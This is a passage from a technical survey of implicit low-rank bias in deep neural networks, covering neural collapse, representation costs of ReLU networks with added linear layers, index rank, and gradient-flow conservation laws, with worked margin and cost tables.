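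However, collapse gives the largest margin for whatever norm remains. With ten classes and a product of norm 1, its margin is 0.333, while ten points equally spaced on a circle have a margin of only 0.027 because neighboring classes are 36 degrees apart. The table instead shows the margins for ten classes when each of the L matrices has norm 1.

| Arrangement | Rank | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 6 |
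|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 9 | 0.1111 | 0.0370 | 0.0123 | 0.0041 | 0.0014 |
| Five opposite pairs | 5 | 0.1000 | 0.0447 | 0.0200 | 0.0089 | 0.0040 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.0191 | 0.0135 | 0.0095 | 0.0068 | 0.0048 |

The collapse entries are 9^(−L/2). The circle entries are 0.2(1 − cos 36°)·2^(−L/2), where the first factor is the gap between the correct logit and a neighbor's in a rank-two projection matrix. The opposite pairs overtake collapse at three matrices, and the circle overtakes it at five.

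Garrod and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between discrimination and confidence. The low-rank solutions separate the classes less well relative to the size of the logits, but their larger logits lower the training loss.

In their simulations of networks of width 100 with ten classes, the effective rank of the final logit matrix fell with depth, as predicted. The outcome still varied between runs, which is consistent with the several local optima. One four-matrix network ended with an effective rank of 8.9, which is close to collapse, and another ended with 4.3.

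### The limit of infinite depth

Rank dominates the representation cost at large L, so the best solution for an extremely deep network has the lowest possible rank, which is 2 when there are more than two classes. Among rank-2 solutions, the best one has the smallest product of its two singular values.

Garrod and colleagues solve this second problem under three restrictions. The logit matrix must give identical logits to all examples of a class, it must be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues once repeated columns are merged, and the features must all have the same length. Under these restrictions, the global optimum as L tends to infinity spaces the K classes evenly around a circle. The proof reduces the problem to the angles between classes and shows that the cost falls as the smallest angle grows. It does not rule out a better solution outside the restricted family or establish how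 deep a network must be.

In simulations with 11 matrices, the classes did end up at nearly equal angles in the runs that reached rank 2. These runs were partly regularized, however, because Garrod and colleagues used slight weight decay for the first 200,000 of 300,000 passes through the data to speed up convergence.

The circle is also the best arrangement for a two-matrix network whose hidden layer has only two units. Jiang and colleagues (2023) called the optimal arrangements for such narrow networks softmax codes. Garrod and colleagues found that five-matrix networks that converged to rank r had almost the same normalized margin as two-matrix networks of width r. Greater depth appears to favor the solutions that a narrow layer would require, but at finite depth this has been observed, not proved.

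### How unequal singular values grow apart

The margin problem describes training only at extremely late times, so the early path may decide which local optimum a network reaches. To follow that path, Garrod and colleagues use a special balanced initialization when K is a power of two. Its singular vectors come from a Hadamard matrix, which has orthogonal columns and entries that are all 1 or −1. These vectors stay fixed under cross-entropy training, and each of the K − 1 relevant singular values follows the growth equation with the usual exponent, 2 − 2/L.

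Near zero, the pull is almost the same on every mode but slightly weaker on the larger ones. With two matrices, the smaller modes therefore catch up and the network moves toward collapse. With three or more, the advantage depth gives larger modes outweighs their weaker pull, so small differences in size between modes grow.

The widening stops once the logits are large enough. If the singular values are nearly equal and give a margin of m, their relative differences grow while

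m < K(1 − 2/L)

and shrink afterwards. Garrod and colleagues state the threshold as 1 − 2/L, in units where they divide the singular values by K times the square root of the number of examples per class. For 16 classes, the threshold margin is 5.3 at L = 3 and 8 at L = 4. The loss per example at those points is about 0.07 and 0.005, compared with 2.77 for a uniform guess. Collapse is therefore unstable during almost all of the visible fall in the loss.

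Even when collapse is unstable, the network can stay close to it if the initial differences are small enough. Integrating the linearized equation shows that a small relative difference is proportional to m^(1−2/L) e^(−m/K). If training on 16 classes starts at m = 0.016, a difference grows about fivefold by the threshold at L = 3 and about fourteenfold at L = 4. An initial difference of 0.1 percent would therefore stay small, but one of 10 percent would take the network far from collapse. Smaller starting weights lengthen the unstable phase and increase the amplification.

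Large initial differences between modes can prevent the network from converging to collapse. Suppose eight modes of a 16-class network start at one common value and the other seven at a smaller one, in the pattern that corresponds to opposite pairs. If the ratio of the larger value to the smaller exceeds 1.49 at L = 3, or 1.31 at L = 4, it grows without limit, and the network converges to the opposite pairs.

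In simulations with 16 classes and randomly chosen singular values, this kind of start gave an effective rank of 15 with two matrices and about 4 in the deepest networks. Four is the lowest rank that the Hadamard start allows, so these runs could not have reached the circle. The singular values showed the same early separation from small random starts, but no proof covers those starts.

### Why wide networks stay closer to collapse

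Standard random weights make the initial differences small when the network is wide. For independent Gaussian weights with variance ε²/d, where d is the width, Garrod and colleagues prove that the logit matrix initially moves exactly in the direction of collapse in the limit as d tends to infinity and ε to zero. Wide random matrices nearly preserve the lengths and angles of a fixed number of vectors, so the logits start growing at the same rate in every direction that separates the classes.

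The singular values then start to grow almost equally, so the unstable phase has only small differences to amplify. They can still be nearly equal when the margin passes the threshold, after which collapse is stable. The theorem covers only the first instant of training, and the rest is an argument from continuity. In simulations with ten classes and four matrices, wider networks ended with higher effective rank. Experiments with ResNet-20 image classifiers showed the same general effects of depth and width.

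Width thus works against low rank even when the weights start small. This is separate from lazy training, which requires larger initial weights.

### The same competition under weight decay

Earlier papers had found that collapse is suboptimal in deep networks and attributed this to weight decay. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, studied the linear model with cross-entropy and weight decay, and obtained the same thresholds for depth and number of classes. This agreement is expected because both problems involve a tradeoff between the fit and the sum of squared weights. The 2026 result shows that an explicit penalty is unnecessary, but it still relies on a loss that can always fall further as the weights grow.

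Garrod and Keating also describe the global minimum at large depth L. If the strength of weight decay falls faster than 1/L, the best network classifies every example correctly. After normalization, all but at most two singular values of its logit matrix are zero or shrink at least exponentially with depth. If the strength falls more slowly than 1/L, the penalty outweighs the fit to the data and every singular value tends to zero.

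Garrod and Keating offer a different explanation for the effect of width. Many settings of the weights produce the same logits, and the dimension of this set grows faster with width for collapse than for lower-rank solutions. For ten classes, the dimension for collapse approaches 4.5 times that for a rank-two solution as width grows. In simulations with three matrices, collapse became more frequent as width increased and as weight decay weakened. However, training does not necessarily reach a larger set of solutions more often, and Garrod and Keating call their argument heuristic. The 2026 analysis of the initial direction provides a more specific mechanism.

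*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion for ReLU layers and the square loss. In a purely linear network, the square loss would not produce this competition, because the labels form a target matrix with K equal singular values, which weight decay keeps or removes together. Cross-entropy is less restrictive because the correct logit only has to be the largest. In the ReLU network, the hidden layers can have low rank because the nonlinearity raises the rank before the output.

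The construction assigns each class a different pair of r objects, which gives K = r(r − 1)/2 classes. Most hidden layers encode only the class's two objects, so they have rank r, or roughly √(2K). With ten classes, r is 5, while collapse in this model has rank 10 because its class averages are orthogonal. The last ReLU restores rank 10, so the output can match the labels. Súkeník and colleagues prove that this solution has a lower loss than collapse with four matrices and at least ten classes, or with five or more matrices and at least six classes. Collapse within each class remains optimal in the last hidden layer. In their experiments, stronger weight decay, larger learning rates and narrower layers led to lower rank.

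The pair labels also improve on the linear arrangements in the table above. Removing the part that all ten classes share leaves a rank-four arrangement. With every matrix at norm 1, its margin is 2^(−L)/3, or 0.0208 with four matrices and 0.0104 with five. Both margins are larger than those of collapse, the opposite pairs and the circle, so at moderate depth the best arrangement can have a rank between the two extremes.

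### Other optimizers measure the margin differently

Gradient descent favors a small sum of squares partly because of how it chooses its steps. Spectral descent instead computes the singular value decomposition UΣV^T of the gradient and moves along UV^T, which gives every direction in the gradient the same weight. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits* (2025) explains that the optimizer Muon reduces to this rule when its matrix operations are exact and it does not accumulate past gradients.

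Theory is less developed for several classes than for two. Ravi, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data*, note that the few earlier results applied only to cross-entropy. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, prove that with cross-entropy and a single weight matrix, spectral descent and Muon maximize the margin relative to the matrix's largest singular value. Gradient descent maximizes the margin relative to the Frobenius norm. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026), which studies when Muon loses its spectral bias, associates Fan and colleagues' result with Muon with exact orthogonalization.

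The difference is easy to see with ten classes and one orthogonal input per class. The table gives the size of each logit matrix after scaling it to margin 1.

| Logit matrix | Rank | Frobenius norm | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 9 | 3.00 | 1.0 |
| Identity | 10 | 3.16 | 1.0 |
| Five opposite pairs | 5 | 4.47 | 2.0 |
| Circle | 2 | 37.02 | 26.2 |

Among matrices with margin 1, collapse has the smallest Frobenius norm. Collapse and the identity both have largest singular value 1, and no matrix with margin 1 has a smaller one.

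Fan and colleagues' theorem does not cover products of matrices, but the same comparison suggests that adding layers would no longer favor low rank if each layer were measured by its largest singular value. If that value were 1 in every layer, the product of aligned layers with equal singular values would also have nonzero singular values of 1. The margins at every depth would then be 1 for collapse, 0.5 for the opposite pairs and 0.038 for the circle.

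## Linear layers in front of one ReLU layer

A deep linear network can compute only linear maps, so its bias toward low rank chooses only among those. If a layer of ReLUs follows the stack of matrices, the same bias acts on nonlinear functions. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: [t]_+ = max(0, t). Ongie and Willett study the network

f(x) = a^T [W_(L−1) ⋯ W_1 x + b]_+ + c,

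where a is a vector of output weights, b contains one bias per ReLU and c is an output bias. The vector a counts as a weight matrix, so the depth is L, and L = 2 gives an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer.

The hidden layers can be as wide as necessary, so the product W = W_(L−1) ⋯ W_1 can be any matrix, and networks of every depth express the same functions. Depth changes only the representation cost,

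R_L(f) = min (‖a‖² + ‖W_1‖² + ⋯ + ‖W_(L−1)‖²) over all weights that compute f.

The biases add nothing to the cost. Ongie and Willett divide the sum by L, which changes no minimizer.

### Reduction to a two-layer network

The output depends on the linear layers only through W. By the cost formula for linear maps, the cheapest way to write W as a product of L − 1 matrices has a sum of squares of L − 1 times the sum of its singular values raised to the power 2/(L − 1). Therefore

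R_L(f) = min ‖a‖² + (L − 1)(σ_1(W)^(2/(L−1)) + σ_2(W)^(2/(L−1)) + ⋯),

where the minimum is over two-layer networks that compute f. Weight decay on all L layers thus amounts to training a two-layer ReLU network with a Schatten-2/(L−1) penalty on its inner matrix and an ordinary squared penalty on its output weights. The inner penalty is the sum of squared entries at L = 2 and a multiple of the nuclear norm at L = 3. A purely linear network reaches the nuclear norm one layer earlier, because here the output vector uses up one of the L factors.

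This expression still depends on the relative scale of each ReLU unit's inner and outer weights. Unit k contributes a_k [w_k·x + b_k]_+, where w_k is the k-th row of W. Multiplying w_k and b_k by a positive number μ and dividing a_k by μ leaves the contribution unchanged but changes both parts of the cost. At L = 2, μ can be chosen separately for each unit. The minimum of a_k²/μ² + μ²‖w_k‖² over μ is 2|a_k|‖w_k‖, so the cost is twice the sum of |a_k|‖w_k‖ over the units, minimized over the networks that compute f. With more layers, rescaling one row can change all the singular values of W, so the scales of all units must be chosen jointly.

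Let λ_k be the absolute value of unit k's output weight after rescaling. The k-th row of the inner matrix is then (|a_k|/λ_k) w_k. Write M_λ for the matrix with these rows and ‖M_λ‖_S for its Schatten-2/(L−1) quasi-norm. If we multiply all the rows by a common factor t and divide all the output weights by t, the cost becomes

‖λ‖²/t² + (L − 1) t^(2/(L−1)) ‖M_λ‖_S^(2/(L−1)).

The arithmetic-geometric mean inequality, applied to the first term and L − 1 equal parts of the second, shows that this is at least L(‖λ‖·‖M_λ‖_S)^(2/L). The best t attains this value. Multiplying λ by a constant does not change the product ‖λ‖·‖M_λ‖_S, so we can fix ‖λ‖ = 1 and obtain Ongie and Willett's formula:

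R_L(f) = L · min ‖M_λ‖_S^(2/L).

The minimum (strictly, an infimum) is over two-layer networks that compute f and over positive λ with ‖λ‖ = 1. Each λ_k² is unit k's share of the squared norm of the output vector.

### Cases with an explicit cost

No closed form is known for a general inner matrix when L ≥ 3, but one exists for some arrangements of the units. Suppose every w_k has length 1, so that a_k determines the unit's size.

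- **Rank-one inner weights.** If every w_k is v or −v for a single direction v, M_λ has one nonzero singular value, the square root of the sum of a_k²/λ_k². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its smallest value is the sum of the |a_k|. The cost of these weights is L(|a_1| + |a_2| + ⋯)^(2/L).
- **Orthonormal inner weights.** If the w_k are perpendicular to one another, the singular values of M_λ are |a_k|/λ_k. Minimizing over λ gives L(|a_1|^(2/L) + |a_2|^(2/L) + ⋯), which is the cost of a linear map with singular values |a_k|.
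- **Groups of aligned units.** If the units fall into groups along perpendicular directions, the output weights add up within each group, and each group then contributes as a single unit would in the orthonormal case.

Two perpendicular units with output weights of 1 have a cost of 4 at L = 2 and 6 at L = 3. If both units instead lie along a single direction, the costs are 4 and 4.76. These match the costs of the matrices diag(1, 1) and diag(2, 0), respectively, in a linear network. Ongie and Willett prove more generally that if two functions have the same cost at L = 2 and only one of them has all its units along one direction, that one has the lower cost at L = 3.

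With a single input dimension, the inner matrix is a column and has rank one. The cost is R_L(f) = L(R_2(f)/2)^(2/L), which increases with R_2(f), so the same interpolating functions have the lowest cost at every depth. The same holds for higher-dimensional inputs that all lie on one line. As in a linear network, a minimum-cost interpolant ignores every direction perpendicular to the span of the training inputs, even at L = 2. Extra linear layers can therefore change which interpolating functions have the lowest cost only when the inputs span more than one dimension.

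### Low rank as dependence on few directions

When the inner matrix W has rank r, the function varies only along r directions in input space and is constant along all perpendicular ones. Statisticians call such functions multi-index models:

f(x) = g(v_1·x, ..., v_r·x),

where g can be any function of r numbers. With r = 1 it is a single-index model. For instance, |x_1 + x_2| is a single-index model in the direction (1, 1), although it depends on both coordinates.

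Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most, without using the labels. The representation cost also depends on the labels, so it can favor different directions for the same inputs. Take the inputs (−3, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (3, −1), with labels 1, 0, 1 and 0. The top principal component is close to the first coordinate, and the labels alternate along it. A function of that component alone has to go down, up and down again, which requires output weights whose absolute values sum to at least 2.18. The second coordinate separates the labels, and a single unit, ½[x_2 + 1]_+, fits them with an output weight of 0.5. At L = 3, the representation cost is 5.04 using the top principal component and 1.89 using the second coordinate. If the labels were instead 0, 1, 2 and 3, the single unit ½[x_1 + 3]_+ would fit them, also at a cost of 1.89.

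This also shows why rank cannot be the only consideration at a finite depth. Projecting finitely many distinct inputs onto almost any line keeps them distinct, so a rank-one interpolant almost always exists. On a badly chosen line, however, inputs with very different labels land next to each other, and a rank-one function needs many steep pieces to fit them, which requires more units and larger output weights. Ongie and Willett conclude that the extra layers favor a subspace on which a simple two-layer network can fit the projected data, and that this subspace need not contain the training inputs.

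### Data on two rays

Ongie and Willett work out this trade-off for inputs on two rays from the origin, separated by an angle β between π/2 and π. Let w_1 and w_2 be unit vectors along the rays. One function that fits the data has rank 2 and uses units that point along w_1 for the first ray and along w_2 for the second. Because the angle is obtuse, the units for one ray can output zero on the other.

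The alternative function has rank 1 because all its units point along w_0 or −w_0, where w_0 is the unit vector in the direction w_1 − w_2. On each ray its units rise only sin(β/2) times as fast, so their output weights must be 1/sin(β/2) times as large. At L = 2 the cost is proportional to the sum of the output weights, so the function whose units point along the rays always has the lower cost.

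At L = 3 the comparison involves the nuclear norm. Let A_1 and A_2 be the sums of the absolute output weights that the two rays require when the units follow them, and let u be the first ray's share of the squared output weights after rescaling. The two singular values of M_λ then satisfy

(σ_1 + σ_2)² = A_1²/u + A_2²/(1 − u) + 2A_1A_2 sin β / √(u(1 − u)).

The first two terms together are at least (A_1 + A_2)², and the last is at least 4A_1A_2 sin β. The cost of following the rays is therefore at least 3((A_1 + A_2)² + 4A_1A_2 sin β)^(1/3). The aligned function costs exactly 3((A_1 + A_2)/sin(β/2))^(2/3). This gives Ongie and Willett's sufficient condition for alignment to have the lower cost:

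1/sin²(β/2) ≤ 1 + 4A_1A_2 sin β / (A_1 + A_2)².

They state it in terms of the acute angle between the two lines, θ = π − β, so rays at an angle of β = 0.55π correspond to θ = 0.45π.

In their example the three-layer minimizer aligns all its units when the rays are 0.55π apart. At 0.52π the function that follows the rays has the lower cost at L = 3 as well as at L = 2, so the aligned function is not the minimizer. The angle alone cannot explain this reversal. If A_1 = A_2, both lower bounds hold with equality at u = 1/2, and the aligned function has the lower cost at every obtuse angle. The reversal requires one ray to need more output weight than the other. A ratio of 3 to 1, with A_1 = 3 and A_2 = 1, reproduces the pattern:

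| Angle between rays | Depth L | Cost of following the rays, rank 2 | Cost of aligning the units, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55π | 2 | 8.00 | 10.52 |
| 0.55π | 3 | 9.22 | 9.07 |
| 0.52π | 2 | 8.00 | 10.97 |
| 0.52π | 3 | 9.24 | 9.33 |

Alignment removes the smaller singular value's contribution to the representation cost, but that singular value is already small when one ray needs little output weight. Alignment also increases all the output weights, by 32 percent at an angle of 0.55π and 37 percent at 0.52π. The increase approaches 41 percent as the angle approaches π/2.

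The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because its proof minimizes the two terms separately over u, and a single u may not minimize both. With the same 3 to 1 ratio and rays 0.54π apart, the condition fails but alignment still has the lower representation cost. Adding another linear layer also changes the result at 0.52π. At L = 4, the aligned function has a representation cost of about 9.4, compared with 10.9 for the function that follows the rays.

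### The rank of a function

That a fourth matrix reverses the order is an instance of a general theorem. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, prove that for any two functions of different rank, the one with lower rank has the lower cost once the network has enough linear layers. Their definition of rank uses the function's gradient, so it does not depend on the choice of weights. For a given probability distribution over inputs, let

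C = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)^T].

The singular values of f are the square roots of the eigenvalues of C, and the number of nonzero singular values is the rank of f, also called its index rank. A function with one output has a single gradient vector at each input, and the index rank counts the linearly independent directions this vector takes across all inputs. For example, the gradient of |x_1| is always (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the function has rank 1. For [x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+ and inputs whose coordinates are independent and symmetric around zero, C has diagonal entries 1/2 and off-diagonal entries 1/4, so the singular values are 0.87 and 0.5 and the rank is 2.

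The singular values σ_1, ..., σ_r of a function of rank r bound its cost from below, while its two-layer cost gives an upper bound:

(σ_1^(2/(L−1)) + ⋯ + σ_r^(2/(L−1)))^((L−1)/L) ≤ R_L(f)/L ≤ r^((L−2)/L) (R_2(f)/2)^(2/L).

The lower bound follows from the formula for R_L. Wherever the gradient of f exists, it equals M_λ^T s, where the kth entry of s is ±λ_k if unit k is active and 0 otherwise. Since s has length at most 1, each singular value of f is at most the corresponding singular value of M_λ. For the upper bound, the inner weights can all lie in the r-dimensional subspace along which f varies. The Schatten quasi-norm of a rank-r matrix is at most r^((L−2)/2) times its Frobenius norm, and the smallest possible Frobenius norm of M_λ is R_2(f)/2.

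Both bounds tend to r as L grows, so R_L(f)/L tends to the index rank, just as the cost of a linear map divided by L tends to the rank of its matrix. Ongie and Parhi restate this limit in their general theory of representation costs. Their new theorems concern networks with ReLUs between all the layers, which have the architecture considered here only when L = 2. For L = 2, they prove that a minimum-cost fit to N examples exists and needs at most N² hidden units.

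### Bounds on minimum-cost interpolants

The two bounds also limit the singular values of whichever interpolant has the lowest cost at depth L. Let V_s be the smallest value of R_2(f)/2 among interpolants of rank s or less. A minimizer cannot cost more than the best of these, and comparing the lower bound for the minimizer with the upper bound for that function gives

σ_(s+k) ≤ (V_s/√s) · (s/(s + k))^((L−1)/2).

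With s = k = 1, the second singular value is at most V_1 · 2^(−(L−1)/2), so two more linear layers halve the bound.

If a rank-two function generated the data, V_2 may be far smaller than V_1. Suppose V_2 = 10 and V_1 = 1,000. At L = 9 the third singular value is at most 1.4 and the second is at most 62.5, which still allows a second direction. At L = 21 these bounds fall to 0.12 and 0.98. In a deep enough network, then, every minimizer is close to rank one, even if the true function has rank two. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat the number of linear layers as a setting to tune. In their experiments with up to nine layers, they never saw a network underestimate the rank this way.

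With two layers, the minimizer can have rank 2 even when a single-index function fits the data. Consider three points, with label 0 at the origin and label 1 at (cos φ, sin φ) and (−cos φ, sin φ), where φ is below π/6. The function |x_1|/cos φ fits them and has rank 1, but the unique two-layer minimizer has ReLU units along the two rays from the origin to the other points, so it has rank 2. If the input distribution is symmetric around the origin, the second singular value of this minimizer is greater than sin φ. For φ = 0.2, sin φ is about 0.2, and the bound guarantees that the L-layer minimizer has a smaller second singular value once L reaches 8. The rank-1 function already has a lower cost than the two-ray function at L = 3, because the two rays need equal output weights.

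A second example is parity, the product of d inputs that are each 1 or −1. Parity depends only on the sum of the inputs, so a single-index model can fit it. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford proved in 2023 that every rank-one fit to the full parity data set has a two-layer cost that grows like d^(3/2), whereas fits of higher rank can have a cost proportional to d. The two-layer minimizer therefore has rank above one for large d. The bound of Parkinson and colleagues implies that adding enough linear layers brings all but one of the minimizer's singular values below any chosen level.

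The bound extends to functions whose cost is within a factor C of the minimum, but the right-hand side grows by a factor of C^(L/2). As long as C is below 2, the bound on the second singular value still tends to zero as L grows, but more slowly. At L = 9, it is 0.06 V_1 for an exact minimizer and 0.39 V_1 for C = 1.5.

### What training finds

These theorems describe interpolants of minimum or near-minimum cost, but they do not show what path gradient descent takes or whether it reaches such an interpolant. With weight decay and L ≥ 3, training can stop at a constant function, because the penalty outweighs any improvement in fit when all the weights are close to zero, as it does in a deep linear network.

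Parkinson and colleagues therefore tested trained networks. Their target functions had 20 inputs and 21 ReLU units, with random output weights and biases and a random inner matrix of a chosen rank. An earlier version of the paper compared L = 2 with L = 4, using noiseless labels, training inputs drawn uniformly from −½ to ½ in each coordinate, and a weight-decay parameter of 0.001. The table gives mean squared errors on new inputs from the same range and from a range twice as wide.

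| Rank of target | Training examples | Same range, L = 2 | Same range, L = 4 | Wider range, L = 2 | Wider range, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.12 | 0.0009 | 1.09 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 64 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 42.3 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 128 | 5.97 | 8.04 | 26.8 | 39.2 |
| 2 | 256 | 4.05 | 0.024 | 18.7 | 0.24 |

All of these networks fit their training data almost exactly. With enough examples, adding the two linear layers reduced the error on the original range more than a hundredfold. For the rank-two target and 256 examples, the first three singular values of the four-layer network were about 20, 13 and 0.3, so it had found the correct rank. The two directions it used also nearly matched those of the target.

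With 64 or 128 examples, the four-layer networks also had low approximate rank, but they learned the wrong directions and had higher errors than the two-layer networks, so low rank does not guarantee a good fit to new data. The sum of squared weights was larger after training on 128 examples than on 256, although fitting fewer examples of the same function should not require larger weights. Parkinson and colleagues take this as a sign that training had stopped at a poor local minimum. If so, the failure comes from the optimization rather than from the minimum-cost interpolant.

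The 2025 version added targets of rank 5 and label noise with standard deviations of up to 1. It tuned depth and weight decay on separate validation data, and compared the results with two-layer networks whose weight decay was tuned the same way. On 2,048 test inputs, the networks with extra linear layers needed fewer training examples to approach the lowest error that the noise allows. They also had fewer singular values above 0.001 (the paper calls this count the effective index rank, which differs from the entropy-based effective rank), and their main directions were closer to those of the target. The deeper networks had one more tuned setting, depth, than the two-layer ones, but their sharper drop in singular values is what the theory predicts for minimum-cost solutions.

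The bias suits targets of this kind because a learner that finds the few relevant directions needs far less data. For functions with a bounded first derivative, the best achievable mean squared error with n examples falls like n^(−2/(2+d)) in d dimensions, and like n^(−2/(2+r)) if the function varies along only r directions. With d = 20, cutting the error tenfold takes about 10^11 times as many examples in general, but only about 32 times as many for a single-index function (r = 1). Bach showed in 2017 that two-layer networks of low representation cost achieve the faster rate. Extra linear layers can therefore improve only the constant factor in the error, which can still matter with a few hundred examples.

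Parkinson and colleagues also replaced the added linear layers with ReLU layers and trained these networks on data from a single-index model. The networks did not concentrate their variation in a few directions, and their test error did not improve. In these experiments, the benefit came from the linear layers, not from depth in general.

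## ReLU networks: linear final layers, and ReLU throughout

A network with several ReLU layers has no end-to-end matrix, and its representation cost has no known formula. Some of the linear theory still applies. If the network has one output and ends in linear layers, the weight matrices of those layers approach rank 1. With ReLUs between all the layers, gradient flow can fail to find a low-rank fit, even with only two training examples. The proven bias toward low rank in this case applies to minimum-norm solutions in very deep networks.

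### Linear layers after the ReLUs

*Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) studies networks with one output and no biases. The last few layers are linear, and the layers before them can form any feedforward ReLU network.

If a ReLU neuron has incoming weights w and outgoing weights v, multiplying w by c > 0 and dividing v by c leaves the network's output unchanged, because [ct]_+ = c[t]_+. The loss therefore has zero slope along this rescaling. Under gradient flow, w·(dw/dt) = v·(dv/dt), so ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² stays constant.

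A second law covers pairs of neurons in the same layer. A neuron is active on an example if its input on that example is positive. If two neurons are active on exactly the same training examples, then w_1·w_2 − v_1·v_2 is also constant. Linear neurons count as always active, so between two linear layers the second law holds for every pair. The two laws then give the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of the conserved matrix W_k W_k^T − W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1).

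From here, the argument is the same as for deep linear networks. Because the last layer is a single row, each of the final linear layers, divided by its norm, tends to rank 1 as the weights grow, and adjacent ones align. This result applies only to the layers after the last ReLU, so it does not restrict the features that the earlier layers compute. It does not restrict the function either, because the product of the linear layers is a single row whatever their ranks.

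The ReLU network's loss has kinks where its gradient is undefined and the usual chain rule can fail. Le and Jegelka avoid this problem by assuming that, from some time on, no weight changes sign. They use the identity a[t]_+ = sign(a)·[|a|t]_+ to move the magnitude of every weight back toward the input, leaving only its sign in place. While the signs hold, the network is a fixed function of its path products, each of which is one input coordinate times all the weights along one route to the output. Each path product is linear in each weight. Neurons can still switch on and off, so the assumption does not make the network linear.

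The signs of the weights eventually stop changing if the weights converge in direction to a limit with no zero entries. For ReLU networks trained on the logistic loss, the 2020 theorem on directional convergence guarantees a limit but does not rule out zeros. For example, a neuron that is inactive on every example keeps its weights while the others grow, so its entries in the limit are zero. The stable-sign assumption allows such neurons, but Le and Jegelka's corollary for logistic loss on separable data requires a limit without zeros. The corollary also requires only that the average loss start below the zero predictor's average loss, whereas the 2020 theorem requires the total loss to be below that value.

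### Residual and convolutional blocks

Le and Jegelka's linear version of a residual block maps x to UYx + Zx, where Z is a trained matrix on the shortcut. The weights entering the block's output neurons form the matrix [U Z], and the weights leaving its input neurons form Y stacked on top of Z. These two matrices have the same squared norm up to a constant, but their largest singular values can differ. The rank-one proof requires switching from one matrix to the other at every block, and some precision is lost with each switch.

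Each block loses at most a factor of 2, by the following argument. The largest squared singular value of the stacked matrix is at least that of Y and at least that of Z, so it is at least half their sum. Inside the block, the conservation law implies that the value for Y is at least the value for U minus a constant. The values for U and Z add up to at least the value for [U Z]. Le and Jegelka state their bound with a factor of 8. If N residual blocks lie between a layer and the last layer, at least a share 8^(−N) of the layer's squared norm ends up in its leading direction.

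Any matrix of rank r already has a share of at least 1/r there, so for a layer of rank 100 the bound adds information only when it exceeds 1/100. It does with one or two blocks (1/8 and 1/64) but not with three (1/512). If the factor were 2 instead of 8, the bound would remain useful for up to six blocks.

Convolutional layers cause the same difficulty, because there are two ways to arrange their weights as a matrix. Each weakens the bound by a factor of at most the number of weights in one two-dimensional filter (9 for a 3 by 3 filter) or the number of input channels, whichever is smaller. The first layer after the convolutions adds a factor equal to its larger dimension, which can make the bound useless. In most practical residual networks, the shortcut is a fixed identity instead of a trained matrix. Le and Jegelka prove the conservation law inside such blocks but not between them, because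 the law requires every weight around a neuron to be trainable.

### Partial alignment in AlexNet

Ji and Telgarsky observed their weaker form of the effect when they trained AlexNet with stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They tracked the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm in each of the three final dense layers. This ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank 1 and at least 1/√r for a matrix of rank r.

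The layers had shapes 1024 by 4096, 4096 by 4096 and 4096 by 10, so the lowest possible ratios were 0.031, 0.016 and 0.316. The measured ratios were much higher but did not all approach 1. Ji and Telgarsky found this both with PyTorch's default initialization and with Gaussian weights scaled to give every dense layer a norm of 4.

Le and Jegelka suggest that their weaker bound explains this "reduced alignment". The bound shows how a network can align partially, but it does not fit AlexNet closely. It falls below 1 only for layers with residual or convolutional blocks between them and the output, whereas AlexNet's dense layers come last. If these dense layers were linear and led to a single output, the theorem would give a ratio of 1.

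AlexNet departs from the theorem in two other ways that seem more relevant. First, it has ten outputs, and with ten classes several directions can keep growing. Neural collapse, for example, would give the last layer nine equal singular values and a ratio of 0.33, barely above the minimum. A ratio well above that indicates unequal singular values. Second, AlexNet has ReLUs between its dense layers, so the conservation law no longer holds.

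### Why the law fails for ReLU layers

Take a two-layer network and one training example x on which neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is not. Let δ be minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The example does not move the weights of neuron 2, so

d(w_1·w_2)/dt = (v_1·δ)(w_2·x) and d(v_1·v_2)/dt = (v_2·δ)(w_1·x).

If both neurons were active, each derivative would be the sum of these two terms, so the difference w_1·w_2 − v_1·v_2 would stay constant. The ReLU removes a different term from each derivative, so the derivatives are generally unequal and the difference can change. Le and Jegelka prove that this conservation fails for all the layer types in their theorem.

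The law for single neurons still holds in a ReLU network, so the layers still grow together, but this is not enough to force rank 1. Suppose the training inputs are x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), both with label +1, and the loss is exponential. Suppose also that the input weights of two hidden neurons start at small equal multiples of x_1 and x_2, with equal positive output weights. The inputs are 120 degrees apart, so each neuron is active on only one input, and its input weights change only along that input. By symmetry, both neurons grow at the same rate. The rows of the first layer therefore stay proportional to x_1 and x_2, and its stable rank stays at 1.33 however long training lasts. In a two-layer linear network trained on the same data, both layers would tend to rank 1.

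### A rank-one fit that gradient flow misses

Timor and colleagues prove that something similar happens under the square loss. Their two-layer network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and they train it on two examples. The inputs and targets have unit length, and the targets are linearly independent. The output layer needs rank 2 to produce both targets, so only the rank of the first layer W remains to be determined.

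A first layer of rank 1 can always fit such data. Its two rows point in opposite directions, d and −d, chosen so that each neuron is active on exactly one input. The output layer then maps each neuron's activation to the target for that input.

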